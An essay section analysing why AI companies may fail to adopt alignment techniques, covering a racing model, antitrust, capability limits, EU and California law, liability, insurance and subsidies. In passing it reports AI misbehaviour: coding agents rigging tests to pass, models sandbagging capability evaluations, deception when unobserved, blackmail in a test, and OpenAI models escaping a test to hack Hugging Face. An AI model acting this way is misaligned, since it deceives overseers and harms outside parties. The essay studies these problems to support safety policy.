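Removing the prize for speed achieves 63 of the common rule's 69 percentage points, or 91%. But it achieves only 27 points, or 39%, if the companies already count everyone's losses. The average of the two cases is 65%. The two motives, winning the prize and disregarding others' losses, multiply each other, so neither alone makes companies race this fast.

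The percentages are much less certain than they look. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing on research. When he starts from a 25% chance instead, the prize's average share falls to 44%. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though those don't assume such a fast transition. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the companies won't spend half their computing on research, however strong the contest is.

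The common rule is also close to a complete halt, since it lengthens the transition from 18 months to 69. The model does not count what the public would lose by waiting. If the rule could delay the end of the transition by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

Gan's model casts some doubt on Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one company slows to the common rule's pace, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is large, though only 27% of what the common rule achieves. But the model's three companies are equally careful, whereas Anthropic worries that careless companies would get ahead while it lost its influence and its ability to do safety research. The model includes none of these effects. Whether a lone pause helps depends mostly on how much more careful the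 pausing company is than its rivals, and on how much its continued presence improves their behavior.

In Gan's model, companies offset part of the benefit of better safety techniques by going faster. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their original speed. But they raise the share of their computing that goes to research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the improvement is lost.

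If AI companies all published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. They would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. In practice, companies would probably delay publication or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use what they did publish.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results.

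The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by hurrying. The accord could reduce the danger if the audits lead companies to do more safety research, but his model suggests that the benefit would be limited. In his model, if every company spent 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, racing companies would still face a 54% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4% under a common rule. The model doesn't cover whether the audits would find problems that a company had missed or ignored, though finding them may be the audits' main value.

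### When cooperation might be illegal

AI companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from making deals at their customers' expense. An agreement to delay better products could look like such a deal.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists many ways AI companies could cooperate, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents, sharing alignment methods, pooling computing for safety work, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The antitrust concerns include restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and exchanging sensitive business information. Felstead notes that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even if they would win.

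American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge many others by a *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies this more lenient approach to qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards. Sharing safety tests or alignment methods is therefore probably much easier to defend than agreeing to pause, though the two can overlap, because a demanding safety standard can also delay everyone's products.

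In September 2026, some chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that executives who publicly supported slowing AI development had in effect made an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit may fail, but it gives companies another reason to be careful about what they say to each other. Gan notes that the White House accord may also raise antitrust concerns because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

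Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can already do a lot of joint testing and research, but agreeing to slow down without legal protection would be much riskier.

Under a waiver, companies could use safety meetings to discuss prices or keep out new competitors. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reduce the fear that Felstead describes without giving companies general permission to cooperate. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to determine whether an exemption would hurt customers.

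### A limit for everyone

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

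If companies agreed to stop at a limit until they had adequate safeguards, reaching the limit first would be worth less, and the first company to develop those safeguards could go past it first. Alignment techniques could then help a company win the race. This would work only if someone judged the safeguards strictly and the companies could detect cheating. Gan points out that a company still improves its odds by secretly going faster when everyone else obeys a common rule.

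The companies would also have to measure capability in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers, and developers already track it during pretraining.

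Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that limiting perplexity would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning.

The objection about missing capabilities seems right. Reasoning training can make a model much better at hard math and science, as it did for the model that Huang and colleagues studied, without improving the base model's predictions. Perplexity also depends on the text, because a model predicts familiar kinds of text better. A company could therefore make its model look weaker by leaving out training data that resembles the test.

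Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning matters for alignment too, because that kind of training seemed to make OpenAI's o3 more reward-seeking.

The companies could instead measure performance on real tasks, which would capture more of what matters. But a company near the limit would have a reason not to get the best performance from its model during the test, and a model might deliberately underperform without the company's involvement. OpenAI's framework calls this *sandbagging* and requires the company to overcome it or assume that the model is more capable than its score suggests. A shared limit would need a similar rule, and someone outside the companies to apply it.

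## Barriers compared, and which would likely stall alignment techniques

Most of the eight cases had several barriers at once, so it is hard to single out one as the cause. In the table, running costs include lost customers and delays as well as money.

| Case | Who pays | Who benefits | Must others adopt first? | Switching cost | Running cost | How visible was the harm? | What moved adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
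| Memory-safe languages | Software makers | Users, and often the makers | No | High for old code, modest for new code | Low or negative | Low until an attack | Rust, its use for new code only, and cheap AI rewriting |
| DNSSEC | Domain owners and network operators | Mostly users | Yes, on both sides | Moderate | Key maintenance and the risk of outages | Low | Payments to registrars, provider defaults, automation |
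| Ozone substitutes | Chemical makers and their customers | Everyone, including people not yet born | Partly | High | Moderate | High after 1985 | Expected regulation, trade limits, payments to poorer countries |
| Carbon and methane cuts | Emitters | Mostly everyone else | No, but acting alone achieves little | Small to very large | Negative to high | Gradual, and leaks are invisible | Taxes, bans, and subsidies that made solar cheap |
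| RLHF | Developers | Developers and customers | No | Low | Low | High | A better product |
| Text watermarks | AI companies | Teachers, publishers, readers | No, but unmarked rivals may take customers | Low | Little computing, perhaps lost customers | Low for the company | Mostly European law |
| Costlier alignment techniques | Developers | Mostly everyone else | No, but rivals may gain | Tiny to very large | Near zero to high | Low, mostly seen in tests | Better engineering (the costliest remain unused) |
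| Safety promises | AI companies | Everyone | Yes, for the expensive promises | Low | High if a promise delays a product | Low, mostly in the future | Publishing was cheap, but the promise to pause didn't last |

RLHF and Android's use of Rust improved the adopters' own products or work, and neither needed a law. But companies still skip some methane cuts that would pay for themselves. The IEA's *Making a business case for methane abatement* suggests that companies may lack the staff or specialized services to do the work. Governments have led most of the commitments to cut methane. Voluntary industry pledges alone cover less than 10% of the world's oil and gas production, according to the IEA.

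The forecasts that follow are judgments based on these few cases.

### Private benefit

Techniques that mainly protect outsiders from rare disasters, such as training against power-seeking that never shows up in ordinary use, will probably stall unless someone pushes for them. Developers will probably adopt techniques that correct faults customers complain about. The best evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic both took up RLHF without any law requiring it, but announced watermarks only when European rules arrived.

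A private benefit gets companies to try to fix a problem, but they don't always succeed. In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, described coding agents that changed code so that it would falsely pass its tests. Companies have worked hard to stop this because it makes their agents less useful, but Gleave's engineers still see it often.

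The company that trains an AI doesn't always suffer when the AI misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that rents its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each firm over the fee, after which the firms decide how much more to spend on safety. In this setup, the provider isn't liable for accidents and its reputation doesn't suffer directly, so it gains from safety only through the fees.

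Suppose some safety work would save each of five agencies 20, and the provider can recover half of the savings in fees. The provider will do the work only if it costs less than 50, even though the agencies would save 100. The assumption about reputation is too strong for a company like OpenAI, which was blamed when ChatGPT flattered people. It fits better when customers don't know whose model they are using.

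### Dependence on others

Most alignment techniques work even if other companies don't adopt them. Anthropic's training on ethical advice improves Claude whether or not Google does the same. Signing a domain name, by contrast, helps only if others check the signature. Other companies matter through competition, which would probably stall techniques that delay a release or expose a company's weaknesses, but probably not cheap changes to training data.

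*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a case of the first kind. It proposes that companies disclose more about their safety research and let hostile reviewers try to replicate the results. It concedes that a company doing this alone would pay for the disclosure, documentation and checking and get nothing in return from its rivals, who could use their speed to win funding and staff.

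The forecast rests mostly on Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause and OpenAI's delay with watermarks. Neither case shows how much a company would have lost by going first, so the barrier could be weaker than executives think.

### Switching cost

A technique will probably stall if it requires a new kind of AI system, as Scientist AI does, but probably not if it adds a step to the existing training process. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering largely fit the current process, in which a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and developers align it afterwards. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment together. *Alignment Pretraining* only adds text to the existing training data and needs no new algorithm.

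A fix can also stall because it arrives too late. Geoff Huston of APNIC thinks DANE, which puts website keys in signed DNS records, might have beaten today's certificate system if engineers had proposed it in the mid-1990s. By the time it was ready, browsers and websites depended on certificates, and switching was too burdensome. A new AI training method could stall for the same reason.

The main reason for doubt is that AI has made large software rewrites much cheaper, though a new kind of AI system would lack the ready-made checks that made those rewrites easy to automate.

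### Running cost

Techniques that add a lot of computing to every answer, or make a model refuse many harmless requests, will probably stall. A safeguard like Anthropic's newer classifiers, which add about 1% more computing, probably won't. Leike guessed that even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive, which gives this prediction limited support.

Adoption depends on how much a fix adds to the cost of the whole product. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that CFC substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Refrigerator makers could accept that because coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. If coolant was 1% of the cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add only 9% to the total. An AI company could less easily absorb such an increase in computing costs, because computing is a large part of the cost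 of answering a question.

Debate would be hard to adopt because, as Dung and Mai note, it needs several AI agents, many rounds of argument and a human judge. It would need far fewer resources if another model could do most of the judging, or if a small amount of debate training were enough, but nobody knows yet whether either would work.

### Invisible harm

Companies will probably act quickly on faults that users can see, such as insults or flattery. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing a model that flattered users within days of its release. Companies will probably be slow to pay for techniques against deception that appears only when nobody is checking.

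The ozone case shows how much a problem's visibility can matter, apart from the strength of the evidence. In 1982 and 1983, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and pressure on industry eased. The Antarctic ozone hole was then discovered, and Maxwell and Briscoe say it caught public attention in a way that a "decreasing trend" never could have. Politicians acted while scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the hole.

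A frightening AI incident could have a similar effect, but it might push companies to fix that particular fault and neglect less dramatic ones.

### Doubt that the fix works

Techniques meant to remove hidden goals will probably stall if nobody can tell whether they have worked. Techniques with a quick, trusted test are much easier to justify to a manager. This is partly reasonable, since a company may be right to decline an unproven technique.

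Measuring alignment is getting harder. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, wrote in September 2026 that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He thinks auditors will need new techniques, such as examining a model's internal workings. Gleave says AI research assistants may speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, because capabilities progress is easier to measure.

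Some benefits also appear only after adoption. Rust's advantage in code review at Android grew a lot between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the team had become better at Rust. A company that insisted on seeing this benefit before adopting Rust might never have found it.

### Fewer companies, but nearly all of them matter

DNSSEC needs action from millions of domain owners, while only a few companies train the strongest AI models, and that smaller number should help adoption. Ozment and Schechter say adoption may happen naturally when one group is large enough to pass the tipping point and coordinated enough to ensure its members adopt. Five of the leading developers have already signed the White House accord.

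Gleave is less comfortable about the number of developers. He observed in late 2025 that more developers in several countries were reaching or approaching the frontier, despite the rising cost of training. Some release models that anyone can download. For many risks, he says, "we're only as safe as the least safe model", because someone who wants help with an attack will look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

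Suppose each developer has an independent 90% chance of adopting some safeguard against misuse. The chance that all of them adopt it is 59% with five developers and 35% with ten. The safeguard may do little to stop a determined attacker unless every developer adopts it, whereas DNSSEC protects some lookups even when only partly adopted. The problem is less severe for misalignment, because each developer that adopts a good technique at least removes the danger from its own models.

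AI developers also suffer some of the harm themselves. A model that lies about finishing a task is a worse product, whereas damaging the ozone layer didn't make CFCs work any less well in refrigerators. But the harm to the developer may be too small to change its behavior. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 essay by someone who had worked in computer security since 2000, gives the example of the retailer TJX, whose share price soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history and millions of dollars in fines.

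### Could safety become a selling point?

Gleave wants researchers to develop safety techniques so good that every company would choose to use them. His example is RLHF. No law requires it, but a company that didn't use it would be at a disadvantage. He thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie to them about its work. They can't easily compare models' honesty, so he also wants research that would show customers and governments how safe different models are.

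This seems right for faults that a customer might come to recognize, such as false claims of success. It is less promising for a fault that appears only in rare situations, because a safer model would look the same as a less safe one in daily use.

Making safety a competitive advantage could also lead a company to keep its best technique secret, which *On closed-door AI safety research* calls "safety hoarding". The company might want to be known as the only safe one, or expect future laws to favor whoever can already comply. It might also hide a technique that works but would be expensive to use. Companies don't always do this, since Anthropic has published its ethical-advice training and its classifiers, but outsiders can't count the techniques that companies keep secret.

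*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* raises a more basic objection to relying on voluntary adoption. ("P doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) If cautious companies adopt new safety techniques and slow down while reckless ones don't, a reckless company is more likely to end up in front. This assumes the techniques slow companies down. If they had a negative alignment tax, the cautious companies would pull ahead instead, so the objection strengthens Gleave's case for techniques that improve the product. It is much more worrying for techniques with a high alignment tax.

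### Alignment as clean energy

AE Studio, the software company that argued for a negative alignment tax, has also compared alignment to clean energy. People dismissed solar power for decades as an expensive luxury, but it is now often cheaper than fossil fuels. AE Studio hopes that early investment in alignment research could likewise make aligned AI the obvious commercial choice.

Part of the comparison holds up well. Early buyers of solar panels paid for improvements that later buyers got cheaply, and a company that copies a published alignment method similarly benefits from work that others paid for. AE Studio also lists ten papers as evidence that alignment techniques can improve performance. These offer some support, though one is about reducing the performance loss that RLHF causes.

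But electricity from a solar panel is the same as electricity from coal, so a buyer only has to compare prices. Two AI systems can do a job equally well while one has a dangerous tendency the buyer can't see. Cheap, useful alignment methods could therefore become standard even if they wouldn't prevent a disaster.

Time is another barrier, because AI changes much faster than earlier fixes took hold. Solar panels took decades to become cheap, and even Android needed about six years to cut memory errors to a small share of its vulnerabilities. When Gleave spoke in late 2025, reasoning models had been widely available for only about a year but had already made some safety training more costly. One reader objected that AE Studio's plan assumes nobody will build a dangerous superintelligence with current methods before the investment pays off. AE Studio replied that it was hopeful but didn't know.

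### Lessons from computer security

*Security Mindset* gives less reason for hope. It reports that the best predictor of how many security flaws an organization's software had was how strongly the organization's leaders supported security, including through rewards and punishments. One employer threatened to fire any developer who marked a security flaw as closed without fixing it. If AI companies are similar, the same technique could succeed at one company and stall at another for reasons that have little to do with its cost.

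The essay also describes a client that had the same flaw every year because it blocked only the specific attack the author had just reported and left the underlying mistake in place. Training a model on near-copies of a well-known safety test is much the same. The author had more success with changes that made a mistake impossible, such as no longer letting web programmers manage memory directly, and found such solutions for about 80% of web vulnerabilities. But most AI researchers probably wouldn't accept such tight limits on how they work.

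The author worries most that software engineers learned from many failures, while the first serious failure of a very powerful AI might kill everyone. New guidelines described by APNIC recommend that resolvers' caches drop a changed DNSSEC fingerprint within 5 to 15 minutes, so that a domain owner can quickly undo a mistake. A company that loses control of a superintelligent system may not be able to undo its mistake at all.

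AI developers can learn from smaller failures, such as blackmail in a test or a break-in during a security exercise. But some faults may appear only once a system is far more capable, and the earlier failures may be a poor guide to them.

Readers raised several objections to the essay:

- A few security experts knew the right fix for the client's type of flaw from the beginning, while nobody knows the right fix for alignment. The author answered that even a known fix had spread slowly, which is if anything a point in favor of the comparison as far as adoption is concerned.
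- The essay says that formal proofs of security are impossible. In fact, a program can accept code that it can prove safe and reject everything else, and the author agreed. Rust's compiler works roughly like this. For alignment, someone would first have to define exactly what to prove.

Other critics of the analogy argue that computer security involves an opponent who adapts, whereas training a model does not. This is a good reason not to treat every alignment problem as a security problem, but it no longer applies if training produces a model that tries to get around its safeguards. Critics also say that security researchers have an incentive to report failures that hardly matter, which could make them too pessimistic about AI.

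### Which cases people remember

The eight cases here can't show how often fixes go unused. People write about DNSSEC because it has spread so slowly, and they rarely write about a fix that everyone adopted within a year. Suppose that 80 of 100 known fixes spread quickly and 20 stall, and that people study half of the stalled ones but only one in 40 of the others. They will have studied 12 cases, of which 10 stalled, and might conclude that 83% of fixes stall when the true figure is 20%. The eight cases are more useful for seeing which barriers mattered once a fix had run into trouble.

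Famous successes can make the methods behind them look more reliable than they are. The Montreal Protocol ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), but few other treaties have done nearly as well.

Whether a case counts as a failure also depends on when someone assesses it. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reports that the number of signed .com names rose from 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million three years later. That growth was fast, but about 95% of .com names were still unsigned.

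Some of the unused fixes weren't worth using. In a 2015 version of their Michigan study, Fowlie and colleagues estimated a return of −9.5% a year on home insulation and similar work, even counting the benefits to society, although they used a much lower estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide than the EPA adopted in 2023. DNSSEC adds little to ordinary web browsing, and watermarks on computer code are barely detectable. An alignment technique could stall for an equally good reason, so predicting that companies won't adopt it doesn't imply that they should.

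The AI cases are also biased, because they come mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which publish a lot about safety. Companies that do less safety work tend to publish less about it, so the barriers may be higher at the companies with the weakest safeguards.

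## Laws, liability, insurance and subsidies

Raising the pressure p or lowering the cost c may lead a company to adopt an alignment technique it would otherwise leave unused. Laws, liability and insurance mostly raise p, while subsidies lower c. A law that binds every company also lowers c, because rivals can no longer win customers by skipping the technique. Such a law also avoids the antitrust risk of a private agreement between companies.

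### Who pays for safety training

The October 2026 model of travel agencies that rent a chatbot, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also covers what regulation would do. For one agency, the total amount of safety training is

k + g^ρ

where k is the number of training examples the agency collects and g is the number the provider collects. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less relevant to the agency's work. With ρ = 0.5, 400 of the provider's examples are worth 20 of the agency's.

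Let φ be the share of the agencies' savings that the provider recovers in fees. If it charges by subscription and the agencies also do some training, it collects about

φ^(1/(1−ρ))

times as many examples as would maximize the whole industry's profit. With φ and ρ both at 0.5, that is a quarter. The agencies would be better off if they all paid for more, but each bargains separately.

The agencies have the opposite problem. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so it gains much more than the industry as a whole. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (γ = 0.5 in the model), an agency gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does. If doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, each agency aims for about 1.5 times the training that would maximize the industry's profit. In this example, that is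 still slightly less than would be best when customers' gains from the service are included, even before counting the harm that accidents do to customers.

A minimum standard for the provider can have little effect on the chatbots' safety. Suppose each agency wants a total of 100, of which the provider supplies 20 with its 400 examples. If a law makes the provider collect 2,500, its contribution rises to 50, and each agency cuts its own from 80 to 50, leaving the total at 100. The law may save money, since the agencies no longer repeat one another's work, but the chatbots become safer only if the provider has to collect more than 10,000 examples. A standard for the finished chatbots applies to the total directly. Requiring 120 would raise every agency to at least that level, though requiring 80 would change nothing because the agencies already reach 100. If the standard is too strict, agencies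 may give up on the chatbot or the provider may leave the market.

The model assumes perfect enforcement, and that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. It covers ordinary errors, such as bad advice and toxic answers, which become steadily rarer with more training, but it leaves out catastrophes. The agencies care about ordinary errors because they lose money when one happens, whereas most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. The finding that competition encourages safety spending therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about catastrophes.

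### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which gives the text of the law, says developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

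A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to explain that judgment to the European Commission's AI Office. The risks they must always consider include loss of human control over the model. Companies that don't follow the code must show that they comply in another adequate way.

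These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The rules cover any model on the EU market, so a developer can't avoid them by being based elsewhere. The ozone treaty's trade limits similarly affected producers in countries outside the treaty.

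*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, explains that the AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most capable models.

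The AI Office may not have enough people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

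The EU has postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The separate duties for general-purpose models remain in place, but the delay may slightly reduce pressure on developers, because a company that had to meet the high-risk rules would have had more reason to ask its supplier for a reliable model.

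### What California requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these larger companies to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send summaries about models they use internally to the state. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

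The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025) of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company under the stricter duties. A company that would lose far more by delaying a model has little financial reason to fear one penalty, though it may fear the publicity.

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. The company can also weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, a company could make a change like Anthropic's decision to drop its implied promise to pause.

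California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this clearly increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover this, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

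OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but in August asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company may prefer a stricter law after an accident partly because the law would also bind its competitors. New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026).

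### Do these laws require alignment?

Neither the EU nor California requires any particular alignment technique. California mostly requires disclosure and process. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks, but its code calls only for "appropriate" safeguards. The examples include filtering training data and training a model to refuse some requests, but also monitoring its answers and limiting who can use it, so a company could often comply without changing what the model is inclined to do.

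One passage in the code could put more pressure on developers to use better techniques. Under it, appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. If training on ethical advice, as Anthropic does, became the accepted standard, a competitor with a clearly worse method might have to justify it to the AI Office. This resembles Anthropic's promise to try to match better safeguards, except that a regulator would oversee it. However, the passage is in the code's introductory principles, and it doesn't specify which alignment methods count as state of the art.

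The US has no comparable federal law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Axios, Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

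An investigation like this can raise p without a new law. If the FTC punishes companies for breaking safety promises, they have more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to make only vague ones.

### What a company stands to lose

*Liability* means that a company has to pay for harm it causes. Like a carbon price, it turns part of e into p and leaves the company free to choose how to prevent the harm. But it works only if victims can trace the harm to the company and the company is able to pay.

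Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and an alignment technique that costs $80 million a year would halve that chance. The technique is worth using, because it prevents $500 million of expected damage a year. But if the company has only $100 billion to lose, the technique reduces its own expected losses by just $50 million a year, so it declines. Making the company liable for the full trillion wouldn't help, because it can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*.

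Compulsory insurance can help. If the company must carry $200 billion of cover, a premium equal to the expected payout is $200 million a year, and the technique lowers it to $100 million. That saving alone is more than the technique costs. But the insurer will lower the premium only if it can verify that the company uses the technique and that the technique works. Otherwise, the company has no more reason to adopt it than before.

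### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because they no longer bear the full loss from an accident. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. (He works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.)

An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants fewer of them. It can charge safer companies less, inspect them, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards. Insurers have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. But some have set prices too low to win customers, and others have rewarded box-checking or encouraged companies to hide information.

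Trout argues that insurers can improve safety most where companies would otherwise take far too little care. He suggests that frontier AI developers may do so because they compete intensely for market share, safety research by one company benefits its rivals, and founders may be overconfident. He also considers whether developers could pay for a catastrophe and whether they might expect a government bailout. Insurers can add less for small accidents and faulty products, because customers already punish careless companies. They could help most by preventing catastrophes that harm outsiders, which is also where the travel-agency model is least reassuring.

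Trout doesn't expect the market to realize this potential by itself. He thinks a broad requirement that companies could meet with any cheap policy would do little good, so he proposes compulsory cover for catastrophes only, from one specialized insurer for the few major developers. Ideally it would be a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, so that each developer would share in the others' losses and have a reason to want them to be careful. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a *pure captive*, an insurer it owns that covers only its own risks, since that mostly moves the risk around within the company. He also favors rules under which the developer pays even if nobody proves it was careless.

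A single insurer wouldn't need to cut prices or skip inspections to win customers. But if it required the same technique from every developer, they would all share that technique's weaknesses. It would also struggle to set prices, because there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. It could still charge less for safeguards that seem sensible, but like everyone else, it would lack a trusted test of whether a technique works against hidden goals.

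Insurance also can't cover a disaster that leaves nobody to pay or collect. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. This would give companies a reason to prevent disasters that no court could make them pay for, but only if smaller accidents come first and judges can recognize which ones could have become catastrophes.

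### Paying for alignment research

Governments can lower c by paying for research and giving away the results. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a programme of more than £15 million for alignment research, funded by governments, companies and charities. The institute also gives away Inspect, a software tool for testing AI models. California's SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

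Research grants mainly reduce the development tax. Every developer can use a method that one team works out, so each company would like the others to pay for the research, which makes it a natural thing for governments to fund. A grant doesn't cover the cost of running an expensive technique on every answer. Like carbon capture, such a technique would need permanent subsidy or pressure unless researchers found a cheaper version. Outside researchers may lack access to the strongest models, so their methods may need more work before a developer can use them.

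A government could instead pay part of a company's own safety costs. In the travel-agency model, the subsidy should go to the agencies if they do some of the training, and to the provider if they don't. The provider's training can be worth more to the industry than the provider earns from it, so the government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

The danger of a subsidy is that it pays for work companies would have done anyway. If a company already planned to spend $100 million on RLHF because customers like the result, a 50% subsidy costs taxpayers $50 million without changing what the company does. Subsidies do more when they go to techniques with a small b and a large e. But companies have an incentive to label ordinary product work as alignment, and officials may struggle to tell the difference.

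### Can a law require what nobody can check?

A serious objection to binding rules is that inspectors can enforce only what they can check. A law that requires a specific technique may also keep it in use after researchers find a better one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can expose people to serious harm. A law written in 2022 might have required RLHF, which companies were adopting anyway and which doesn't reliably prevent deception.

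A law can require a result and let companies choose the method. The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs without specifying what should replace them, and marking laws in Europe accept methods other than watermarks. The EU code also recognizes alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. This approach works well when officials can measure the result, as they can by counting tonnes of CFCs. They have no comparable measure of alignment, and requiring a score on a known test would encourage companies to train on near-copies of the test.

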